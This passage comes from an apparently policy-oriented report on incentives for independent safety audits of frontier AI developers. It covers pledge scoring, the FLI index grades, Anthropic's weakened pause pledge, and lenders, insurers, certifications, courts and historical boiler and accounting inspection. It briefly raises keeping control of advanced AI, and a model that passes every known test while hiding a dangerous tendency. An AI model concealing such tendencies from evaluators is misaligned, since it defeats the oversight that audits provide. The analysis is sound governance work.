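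A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without publishing such evidence. Secrecy about how a company guards its model weights can be sensible, but at least one company had published an answer to each question on that subject, which suggests that others could have done so safely. The researchers also had no baseline from before the promises, so a high score does not prove that a promise changed what a company did.

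The individual answers are more informative than the average. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent and those in the second averaged 44.6 percent, so the early volunteers did more, or at least published more. They also included most of the largest developers, which have more money and face more public scrutiny.

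Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state what evidence would show that the company has kept it, fit the kind of company making it, and be followed by a public report, perhaps six months later. Anyone negotiating a promise of an audit could ask for all three at the outset.

### The grades of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has graded AI companies since 2024. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies.

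| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | D | No |
| xAI | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− | No |
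| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D− | No |

The four companies that ignored the survey came in the last four places, partly because openness counts towards the grade, so their silence counted against them publicly. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that companies had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, but that it now influenced their internal discussions. He has an obvious interest in believing this. Between the last two editions, one company's overall grade rose and four fell, which suggests that bad grades do not reliably shame companies into improving.

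The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of the weakened pledges now depend on what competitors do. All four companies were among the best graded. No company received more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

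As Axios noted, several of the seven reviewers are known for their alarm about advanced AI, and a different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not why it didn't answer the survey. The weakened pledges are firmer evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

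### Anthropic's pause pledge and the November statement

Anthropic has built its name on safety more than any of its rivals has. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause. A serious argument for such a change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk. But the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, described a vicious cycle in a newsletter issue, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*: looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen further.

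In Spence's terms, the pledge was a poor signal from the start. Anthropic gave up very little by making it, so a careless company could have made it too. The pledge would have become a real burden only when the company had to pause, and by then the company could rewrite it. A promise to undergo an audit has the same defect if the company can cancel without penalty once the auditor starts asking awkward questions.

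On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accused it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, using its safety reputation to court investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A few work for or have founded AI companies, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

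Anthropic had the best grade in the July index, and it had already let METR, an outside evaluator, review one of its reports on sabotage risk. Neither protected the company when Tegmark and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers who produced the grades, both signed the statement. Their signing was consistent with the index, where Anthropic's top grade was still only a C+.

The signatories say they singled out Anthropic because, although its rivals are racing too, only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. OpenAI had behaved in much the same way. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within a single fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares.

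The episode only partly supports the view, which a director at Tarnbrook might take from it, that openness to outsiders invites attack. The critics based the accusations in their statement on Anthropic's warnings, its marketing and the changes to its published policy, not on anything an outside evaluator found. Tarnbrook could reduce the risk of attack by announcing exactly what its auditor examined and at what assurance level, without calling itself a safe company.

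An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. Anthropic has succeeded commercially. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the proceeds of the share sale at a record $81.3 billion, nine months after the company dropped its pause commitments and a day after the statement. There is less evidence of a race to the top, since the index found three of Anthropic's main rivals weakening the same kind of pledge.

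### Customers, staff, officials and the public

Andrew King, who co-wrote the chemical industry study, argues in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that self-governance works only if people outside the industry reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. The people whose opinion matters to an AI company vary widely in their ability to do either.

Customers can act against a single company by buying from another, and a hospital or bank can employ someone to read an audit report properly. This makes them a good audience for claims about reliability and data security, where a failure would hurt them directly. They have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, and leaving a supplier whose model suits them better may be costly.

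Staff may be the best audience for a first audit. They can understand a technical report, they often know when a public claim is false, and the company needs them. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Their departure gave OpenAI a competitor that investors now value at about a trillion dollars. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety in September 2026, and in November he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

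This pressure may weaken as a company grows. Anthropic started with a small group, mostly from AI safety research, and now has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its early culture. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to want an auditor's bad findings kept private. Someone inside a company who wants an audit would therefore do well to ask for it while people who joined for safety reasons still have influence.

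Officials have more power than anyone else to reward a careful company, for instance by giving weight to its audit when they buy AI or write rules. They can also treat careful and careless companies alike. Barnett and King recall that when the American government could not establish which chemical companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all of them for the clean-up. A company with a good audit report can at least show officials that it is possible to tell companies apart. But officials also want things other than safety from AI companies. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models and sought defence work.

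The public bears much of the risk and has the least information about any one company. Most people will never read an audit report, so simple grades are useful even though they are crude. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen on a similar index of technology and telecoms companies, which found that it gave campaigners information they could easily use. Public anger can also move governments, as it did before the White House accord of September 2026. But public anger is a poor way to reward the most careful company, because frightened people tend to blame the whole industry.

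Reputation is therefore more useful for getting a company to agree to an audit than for holding it to the agreement. The four weakened pledges show that a company may lose little by changing its mind when its competitors are doing the same. Anyone who has a company's attention after a resignation or a bad grade should use it to get a signed contract that names the auditor, sets a publication date and requires public notice if either side ends the work early.

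## What customers, insurers, investors and courts can offer

Tarnbrook's directors refused to go first because their total came to −15. Customers, insurers and lenders could make up the difference with money. Suppose a bank offers a contract worth 8 in profit if Tarnbrook hires an auditor, an insurer cuts its premium by 5, and a lender cuts its interest charges by 3. The total rises to +1 and the directors accept, although no single offer would have persuaded them. These terms also help hold Tarnbrook to its promise, because the discounts can stop the day it dismisses the auditor.

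| Party | What it wants from an audit | How the reward reaches the company | Strength in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Evidence that a product works and keeps data private | Contracts open only to audited suppliers | Growing for AI agents, weak for frontier models |
| Government buyers | The same, plus protection for the public | Conditions in tenders | Potentially large, but mostly a recommendation |
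| Insurers | Fewer claims | Lower premiums, or cover that the company could not otherwise get | A few specialist policies |
| Lenders | Better odds of repayment | Cheaper or larger loans | Well documented for financial audits, unproven for safety |
| Shareholders | Fewer expensive surprises | A higher share price | Little evidence |
| Courts | Proof of reasonable care | Lower damages | Uncertain, and an audit can also count against the company |

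### What lenders pay for an ordinary audit

The best evidence that outsiders reward voluntary audits comes from company accounts. American companies with publicly traded shares or debt must have their accounts audited, but most private companies can choose. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2010) compared the interest paid by audited and unaudited private companies. Minnis had confidential access to a database that accountants and banks use to compare their clients. His main analysis used 26,005 annual records from 2001 to 2008. The companies were mostly small, with median assets of $2.6 million, and about a quarter had an auditor.

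A well-run company may both choose an audit and get a low interest rate, so simply comparing audited and unaudited companies could mislead. Minnis therefore modelled the choice of an audit and the interest rate together. He used differences between states in tax rules and accountant licensing, which affect how readily companies get audits but should not directly affect their interest rates. He estimated that audited companies paid interest rates 0.64 percentage points lower. *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, a commentary on his work, gives the figure as 0.69. At the lower figure, a company that owes $2 million saves $12,800 a year.

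Lenders also seemed to make more use of audited figures. Interest rates followed a company's financial ratios more closely when an auditor had checked the accounts, and audited profits predicted the next year's cash flow better than unaudited profits did. So the audit did more than show that a company could afford one. The benefits were greatest at smaller companies, probably because the auditor made up for weak internal accounting. By analogy, a safety audit might help most at a developer with a small safety team.

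Other studies differ on the size of the discount and whether it exists. Minnis cites one that found a discount of 0.25 points in the loan files of two banks, and another that found no link in a Federal Reserve survey of small companies. *Cost of debt for private firms revisited* (Ichev, Koren and colleagues, 2026) found that among 7,420 small private companies between 2006 and 2022, those with voluntary audits paid about 1.7 points more. It made no difference whether the auditor came from one of the four largest firms.

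Their explanation is that risky companies struggle to borrow and hire an auditor to get a loan at all. The lender then lends to them but still charges for the risk. Both patterns are plausible, depending on which companies volunteer. An AI company that invites an auditor in might be proud of its safeguards, or it might have just lost a large customer after an accident. Outsiders can't tell which from the hiring alone, so they also need the auditor's findings.

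### What the choice itself reveals

A change in British law allowed researchers to separate the value of being audited from the value of choosing to be audited. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) studied companies that all had to have an audit until 2003 and could decide for themselves from 2004. Of 5,139 small private companies, 3,440 kept their audit in the first year and 1,699 dropped it, according to *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article Lennox wrote for ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body.

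The companies that kept their audit after it became voluntary had an auditor in both years, so the amount of checking had not changed. Their credit ratings still improved, even after the researchers adjusted for changes in the economy and in the companies' size and performance. The new information was that these companies wanted an audit when they could have refused one. Ratings fell at the companies that dropped the audit, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the loss of checking and how much from the bad signal. Those companies had also paid less for their compulsory audits, an average of £4,270 compared with £5,680 at the companies that kept theirs. The gap remained after adjustment for company size and audit firm, which suggests that they had been buying as little auditing as they could.

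A lender can learn from a borrower's choice to be audited. Suppose two-thirds of borrowers are careful and default 2 percent of the time, while the rest default 8 percent of the time. If everyone must have an audit and the accounts look alike, the lender has to price every loan for a default rate of 4 percent. If only the careful borrowers choose an audit, the lender can price their loans for a 2 percent default rate and the other loans for 8 percent. Requiring every company to be audited removes this information, though it also covers those that would have refused.

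A frontier AI company can therefore get credit for volunteering to be audited only until a law such as Illinois's requires it. After that, customers will learn nothing from a company having an auditor, although they may still learn something if it chooses a higher assurance level than the law requires. Anyone trying to persuade a hesitant board can make this point before the requirement takes effect.

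*Real effects of the audit choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White, 2016) also used a natural experiment in which lenders and investors could see which companies had chosen an audit. Companies that chose one borrowed and invested more, and performed better. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of finance and weaker for those with other ways to reassure lenders. This is discouraging for AI, since a company that can raise as much in a share sale as Anthropic did has little need of an auditor's help to raise money.

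Investors and lenders also appear to care whether anyone checks the auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies registered with the American securities regulator, including firms abroad. MIT Sloan describes an analysis by Shroff of nearly 20,000 annual company records from 22 countries. Companies increased their long-term debt by 11.5 percent and their capital spending by 10.9 percent after news that the board had inspected their auditor. AI auditing has no such inspector, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to create one on the PCAOB's model, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

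### Why safety may not earn the same discount

If lenders gave the same discount for a safety audit that Minnis found they gave for a financial one, a frontier company that borrowed $1 billion would save $6.4 million a year, several times the $1 million or more that an AAL-2 audit costs. But lenders give discounts for better odds of repayment. Tarnbrook's lender would care much more about a fault that might get Tarnbrook's main product banned than about one that might help a stranger make a pathogen, unless the victims could make the company pay.

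Accounting also has shared rules, so a bank comparing two borrowers can assume that both auditors meant roughly the same thing by "profit". Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria, so two auditors who report "low risk" may have applied different tests. Lenders can also correct their mistakes, because some loans fail every year. A catastrophic AI accident might not happen for decades, and years without one would provide little evidence of which auditors were good.

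These loans could still be a useful model in one way, because a private company shows its accounts to the bank without publishing them. Tarnbrook could likewise give a lender or insurer the full audit report in confidence and avoid most of the public embarrassment that made going first unattractive. The public would learn less, but the lender or insurer could charge Tarnbrook more if the report was bad.

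### What insurers would pay to prevent

An insurer loses money when a policyholder causes harm, which is why insurers once backed the testing of boilers and electrical goods. Suppose an AI company buys a policy that pays up to $100 million, and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 4 percent a year without an audit and 2 percent with one. The audit cuts the insurer's expected payout from $4 million a year to $2 million. If the insurer passes on the whole saving, the company's premium falls by $2 million a year, twice the price of a $1 million audit.

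By the same arithmetic, insurers have little reason to pay for audits that prevent catastrophes. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the policy pays at most $100 million, so the insurer's expected loss is only $100,000 a year. The insurer would not pay for even an AAL-1 audit, which costs $300,000 or more, if it removed that risk completely. Insurers are therefore likely to press for audits of frequent, moderately expensive failures.

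The insurance now on sale fits this pattern. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) insured an AI agent from ElevenLabs, a voice AI company. *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026) describes the policy as the first for an AI agent. It covers data leaks, advice the agent had no authority to give, and false statements by the agent that cause financial loss. These risks worry a business that wants an agent to handle its phone calls, but they have little to do with the theft of model weights or the making of weapons.

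A general business insurance policy may cover AI harms without mentioning them, which can leave a developer insured even though no insurer has asked about safety. By January 2026 insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude these harms, and Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide quickly one way or the other. Either decision could help. If regulators allow the exclusion, a developer that wants cover must go to a specialist insurer, which can ask for an audit. If they refuse, ordinary insurers will know that they carry the risk and have a reason to investigate.

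Brundage expects insurers to act early because "insurance moves fast." The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports his view that they could demand evaluations from developers and from businesses that rely heavily on AI. However, AIUC helps fund his institute, and two of his co-authors on the audit proposal work at AIUC. A rich developer could also pay any claims itself instead of buying insurance, and insurers then couldn't pressure it to accept audits.

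### What the AIUC-1 and ISO 42001 certificates cover

AIUC also wrote AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents that its insurance business builds on. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes a standard with more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society. An accredited auditor collects evidence once a year, and AIUC itself runs technical tests every quarter. Schellman, which Desai runs, was the first accredited auditor. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers to do the part of the work that examines a company's policies and operational controls.

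In October 2026 AIUC gained a much better-known partner, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two bodies call their joint certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification is still a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. It could bring accountants' established rules on independence and quality into AI testing, but its stated subject is business risk, which is narrower than risk to the public.

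Most companies that seek the certificate sell software to other businesses. BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, announced in November that it had earned one, according to Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. According to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75 percent of the requirements. One customer's agent, which answers property enquiries, got its certificate in four weeks. A quick and affordable process suits a small vendor with one agent to sell, but it would be far too shallow for a company that trains frontier models and runs some of them only internally.

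The main weakness is that the same company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies taking fees from the issuers they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That is a real incentive, but only for insured losses, and only to the extent that AIUC, rather than a partner insurer, pays the claims.

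The vendor also chooses its own auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", decides which agent to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Some controls on safety and social effects need closer reading, because a vendor may be able to satisfy them with documents alone.

Certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has a different gap because it does not cover how a company's AI behaves. Accredited bodies certify that the company has a proper management system, with policies, responsibilities and reviews. An orderly process for approving safety filters could therefore help Tarnbrook earn the certificate even if the filters were weak.

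Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under ISO 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Thirteen months later, it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. This is consistent with the certification, because a company can follow a careful procedure when it loosens a rule. A buyer who wants to know how strict a company's rules are has to look beyond its management system.

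### What business and government customers can demand

Business customers can do more than ask for a certificate. A bank, for example, can refuse to buy Tarnbrook's model until an auditor has tested the version the bank will use. Desai says executives need to know who did the assessment, what expertise the assessors had, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. A purchasing department could write a contract that requires the AI company to disclose those four things and to report any major change to the model.

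The demand for AIUC-1 falls mainly on companies that sell finished agents. It could reach the developers of the underlying models if those vendors asked them for evidence too. But a small vendor has little power over a frontier company, and the largest customers may have few alternatives if one model suits their work much better than the rest. A group of banks or hospitals that agreed on the same audit clause would have a better chance of getting a frontier company to accept it.

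A government can also make a company-wide audit a condition of a contract. A bank has no commercial reason to do this, but a government answers to the people who would suffer from a stolen model or an engineered disease. Brundage and colleagues recommend such conditions, with the strictest for health and defence. They would also require frontier companies that sell to governments to hold explicit insurance for AI risks, which would involve an insurer even where the company could afford to pay claims itself.

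For Tarnbrook, a government contract worth 20 in profit would turn the loss of 15 from going first into a gain of 5. The strength of the offer depends on the government's willingness to buy from someone else or go without. Military and health departments want the most capable systems, and an official with an urgent need may waive the audit. A condition that sets a minimum assurance level and makes every waiver public would be harder to abandon quietly.

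### What a stock-market listing adds

Since its listing in November, Anthropic has had to get its accounts audited, but that audit doesn't test whether its safeguards work, and no comparable rule requires a safety audit. Investors could still pay more for the shares if they thought a safety audit made an expensive accident, a lawsuit or a ban less likely. The research on private companies supports this only indirectly, because it concerns loans and financial accounts.

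Like any American prospectus, Anthropic's had to describe the main risks to investors. Such warnings are a poor guide to safety. Careful and careless companies both have a legal reason to warn that their models might cause serious harm, because investors can sue over a serious risk that the prospectus leaves out. The warnings also don't show how likely the harm is.

The same law gives directors and the banks that sell the shares a more personal reason to want an audit. If a prospectus turns out to be misleading, they can often defend themselves by proving that they investigated its claims with reasonable care, and a safety auditor's report would be useful evidence of that. The best time to propose an audit to a company that plans to list is therefore before it files the prospectus, while its directors and bankers are still deciding what they can safely sign.

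### How an audit can help or hurt in court

When someone sues Tarnbrook over harm that its model caused, the court will often ask whether the company took reasonable care. An audit can help Tarnbrook show that it did, provided it repaired the faults the auditor found. But if the auditor found twelve faults, Tarnbrook repaired ten, and one of the other two caused the harm, the victim's lawyers would have dated proof that the managers knew about that fault.

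Not looking for faults, as a cautious lawyer might advise, would also expose Tarnbrook to legal risk. Its staff already write test reports and emails that a court can order it to hand over, and a court can find a company careless because it did not look. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though radios were not yet standard equipment on tugs. As AI audits become cheaper and more common, a company without one will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

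Tarnbrook could have its lawyers commission the audit, which may keep the report out of a later lawsuit. But it risks losing that protection if it shows the report to customers or insurers, and keeping the report secret would mean giving up much of the audit's benefit. A better precaution is to record a decision, a reason and a deadline for every fault the auditor finds. A court is more likely to forgive a reasoned decision to fix a minor fault next month than a failure to respond to a warning.

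### The dispute over liability shields

Some people want the law to go further and protect audited companies from lawsuits. The original version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that an approved private body had certified its model. Supporters of this approach argue that many developers would volunteer for certification, that specialists can update technical standards faster than courts can, and that companies would know in advance what the law requires.

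A complete liability shield for certified companies would give them a strong incentive to accept audits. If Tarnbrook expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and a certificate removes that cost, it will pay for even a very expensive audit. But the shield would also weaken Tarnbrook's incentive to reduce harm. Suppose a new safeguard costs $10 million a year and would cut the expected harm from $50 million to $20 million. Without a shield, Tarnbrook would install the safeguard because it would save $30 million in damages. With a complete shield it would save nothing, so it would install the safeguard only if the auditor insisted, and the victims would bear the loss if the auditor missed the problem.

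A complete liability shield would also encourage developers to look for the most lenient approved auditor. A partial shield would do less harm. If the certificate halved Tarnbrook's damages, the safeguard would still save it $15 million and be worth installing. Lawmakers could instead have courts presume that an audited company took reasonable care, but let victims prove otherwise. Neither version should cover harm from faults the company knew about, and both should expire when the audit's findings do.

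Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, safe harbours for auditors and researchers who work in good faith and follow established practice, designed to avoid a gap in liability. An auditor who fears a lawsuit for probing a model will probe less, so this protection should make audits more thorough without excusing the developer. Protection for developers is harder to justify while auditors have so little experience above AAL-1. It would be unwise to make an injured person's compensation depend on a report that rests largely on the company's own claims.

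### Developers these rewards cannot reach

Businesses can't withhold contracts from a developer that sells them nothing. Safe Superintelligence Inc. is in roughly this position. It doesn't need a certificate to win tenders, and because it has no users, it has little reason to insure against their complaints. Its investors are the main outsiders with leverage over it, and their best chance to ask for an audit is before they provide the next round of funding.

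Developers that give away their model weights are also hard to pressure in these ways. Most of their users never sign a contract with them, and an insurer cannot see what those users do with the model. A victim may struggle to prove which model an attacker used. If the developer is abroad and has no property in the victim's country, a victim who wins a lawsuit may still not be paid.

Companies with plenty of customers can have a similar gap in their audits. A bank that buys access to Tarnbrook's chatbot has no reason to pay for an audit of the unfiltered copy that Tarnbrook's researchers use internally, and neither does an insurer whose policy covers only the chatbot. Unless a government buyer or a large investor insists on an audit of the whole company, Tarnbrook can collect every available discount without anyone examining its most dangerous model.

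## Industries where voluntary inspection came before the law

American businesses let outsiders inspect their accounts, boilers and electrical goods, and hospitals let surgeons inspect their wards, long before federal law gave them a reason to. Investors, insurers and doctors wanted these inspections for their own purposes, and lawmakers later adopted much of what they had built. These cases show a board like Tarnbrook's what the first companies to accept inspection got in return and how much the public learned.

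### Company accounts

By the late nineteenth century, many Americans owned shares in companies that other people ran. Shareholders who feared that managers would cheat them invested less, so an honest manager had good reason to let an accountant check the books. Accountants from Britain, where the profession was older, helped establish the practice.

*Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) traced the spread of auditing using the annual reports of 1,528 public companies. Fewer than 30 percent had an auditor in 1900, but about 80 percent had one by 1933, the year before federal law required annual audits. The economist George Benston put the share of New York Stock Exchange companies with an auditor at 82 percent in 1926 and 94 percent in 1934.

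The companies that never hired an auditor in these years were on average much larger and more profitable than the rest, and more likely to pay dividends. Their shares were also harder to trade. Presumably their shareholders were content to collect the dividends and seldom needed to persuade outsiders to buy their shares. An AI company with plenty of money and no plans to raise more is in a similar position.

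The New York Stock Exchange got more companies to accept audits by using its control over new listings. From April 1932 it asked companies applying for a listing to commit to annual audits, and in January 1933 it announced that applications after 31 July would have to include audited accounts. Binz and Graham (2022) point out in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* that this rule did not bind companies already on the exchange. The exchange had less leverage over those companies because they no longer needed its approval and brought its members business every day.

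The exchange did confront one established company, Allied Chemical, which in 1933 refused to explain its accounts and argued that only its competitors would benefit. AI companies now make a similar argument about their training methods. At a hearing, Allied's president admitted that the largest holding in its $92 million portfolio of securities was its own shares. Time magazine reported that the exchange threatened to stop trading in Allied's shares unless the company gave its shareholders adequate information.

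The exchange was gentler with most companies. In January 1933 its president asked every listed company that had an auditor to send in the auditor's answers to six questions about the scope of the audit and the company's accounting. A committee of the New York Stock Exchange (1933) later explained that these answers were for the exchange's own use and "not for publication". Most companies with regular auditors replied. When the committee found problems, including a few it considered very serious, it raised them privately with the company concerned. In October it set out the general lessons without naming anyone.

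Auditors then had no agreed rulebook. One acceptable way of accounting for the wear on a factory's machines could produce twice the annual cost of another. Letters in the American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934) set out the profession's proposal for starting without a rulebook. Each company would choose its own methods within broad limits, write them down, follow them every year and tell shareholders about any change. The auditor would then report whether the company had kept to its methods. An auditor of an AI company could likewise start by reporting whether the company had followed its own safety policy, and the company would have to announce any pledge it loosened.

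### How Congress came to rely on private auditors

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress set out to regulate the sale of shares. An early version of the 1933 bill would have had government auditors examine companies that issued new securities. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) describes how Colonel Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of accountants, persuaded the Senate committee to drop the idea. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." He also told the senators twice that 85 percent of the companies on the exchange already had independent audits.

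Wiesen found that the senators knew little about auditing and had little patience for it. He thought they gave up the idea of government auditors so easily because they knew so little and had not looked closely at how government audits would work. The laws of 1933 and 1934 therefore left companies paying their own auditors, which is still the weak point of financial auditing. The new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the power to set auditing standards but left them to the profession, at least until a large fraud at McKesson & Robbins came to light in 1938.

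The auditors were also promising less by then. In a 1931 case about a fraudulent company's accounts, a New York court had ruled that outsiders could sue an auditor for gross negligence. Leading firms responded by limiting what they vouched for. The standard report they agreed with the exchange replaced "we certify" with "in our opinion". Bourveau and colleagues found that audit statements grew about 50 percent longer around this time and became much more alike. AI auditors who face lawsuits may well protect themselves in the same way, so readers should compare what auditors promise from one report to the next.

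Economists still disagree about what the laws achieved. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that the requirement raised the share of companies with an auditor by at most 8 percentage points. Companies forced to hire one saw no significant gain in market value, or in how easily their shares traded, compared with companies that had volunteered. George Stigler had earlier compared the first five years of prices for shares issued before and after the 1933 law. According to ProMarket, he concluded that the law had no important effect on the quality of new shares.

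Binz and Graham studied a narrower question, how share prices moved in the three days around a profit announcement. After the 1934 law, prices responded more strongly to a given piece of profit news, which suggests investors found the figures more informative. The increase was larger at companies whose published accounts had previously left out sales, and in the industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more actively. Researchers also disagree about whether fraud was more common before the law. Benston found no evidence that it was, but Joel Seligman criticised his method and found that it was much more common.

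These results can be reconciled. Most companies already had auditors, so an order to hire one changed little. But the laws also made secretive companies disclose more, let investors sue careless auditors, and created an agency that could punish offenders, none of which voluntary practice had done well.

### Boilers

American boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Many factory owners assumed that theirs would explode one day and kill a worker or two. In 1865 an explosion on the Sultana, a Mississippi steamboat, killed more than 1,800 people.

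England organised boiler inspections before the United States did. Fitch recounts in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that a public meeting after an explosion in 1854 led to an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers but paid nothing if one blew up. In 1859 a new company began offering inspection and insurance together. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought this combination to the United States in 1866. Its founders belonged to a discussion club whose members had reasoned that insurance would give owners a motive to accept inspection and would also guarantee its quality. Hartford would have to pay for the damage if its inspector missed a crack.

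In the early years, a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid only about $40 a year. By about 1916, when Fitch was writing, insurers spent roughly half of their premiums on inspection. He thought this was worthwhile because good inspections reduced claims, and warned that an insurer who cut spending on them would probably lose more in claims.

Hartford published its inspectors' findings, mostly as totals. By 1869 it had 2,500 boilers in its care. A monthly report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* mentions slight damage to one of them, in Providence, which Hartford repaired at its own expense. Between 1906 and 1915 its magazine counted 1,685,920 defects, of which 184,240, or about one in nine, were dangerous. The tables listed burned plates, overloaded safety valves and missing pressure gauges but not the owners' names, so an owner could have a fault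 repaired without public embarrassment.

### A boiler that passed its inspection

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. The boiler had been inspected and insured since it was new in 1891. Less than three months before the explosion, a Hartford inspector had examined the inside and declared it perfectly safe.

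Hartford gave its own account in *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in *The Locomotive*. It said the likely cause was a crack where two plates overlapped, which no known test could detect until it broke through the metal. Hartford had an interest in saying so, as did the three insurance inspectors who testified at the inquest, but two state inspectors agreed with them. The district attorney blamed the man who had devised that type of boiler.

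The explosion exposed a limit of Hartford's method. An inspector can find a worn or badly run boiler, but preventing a fault that nobody can see requires rules for building boilers. Hartford had written such standards in 1888, and Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* notes that the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them, but manufacturers could still ignore them. For AI, the parallel would be a model that passes every known test but has a dangerous tendency that none of them reveals. An auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed good practice, even though that practice was inadequate.

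In December 1906 another shoe factory blew up, in nearby Lynn. The Boston Globe (1906) reported that its boilers were not subject to state inspection. Massachusetts then passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) dates the law to 1907, while the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) dates it to 1909 in its own chronology. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", according to Ahern's history. ASME helped overcome their resistance.

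Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, so a manufacturer that sold boilers across the country had to expect different rules in each state. The engineers began work on a common code that year and published it in 1915. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to apply the code consistently, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". The code grew from 114 pages in 1915 to more than 16,000 in the 2001 edition, and according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states have now written parts of it into law.

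The laws also kept the insurers' inspectors. Connecticut's current law lets an insurance company's inspector who has passed a state exam do the official inspection. The insurer pays the inspector and must send the state a report. The state issues the operating certificate and can withdraw the inspector's licence. A similar arrangement might suit AI, where private firms will probably have more expertise than the state for some time, but it depends on officials who can understand the reports and are willing to withdraw licences.

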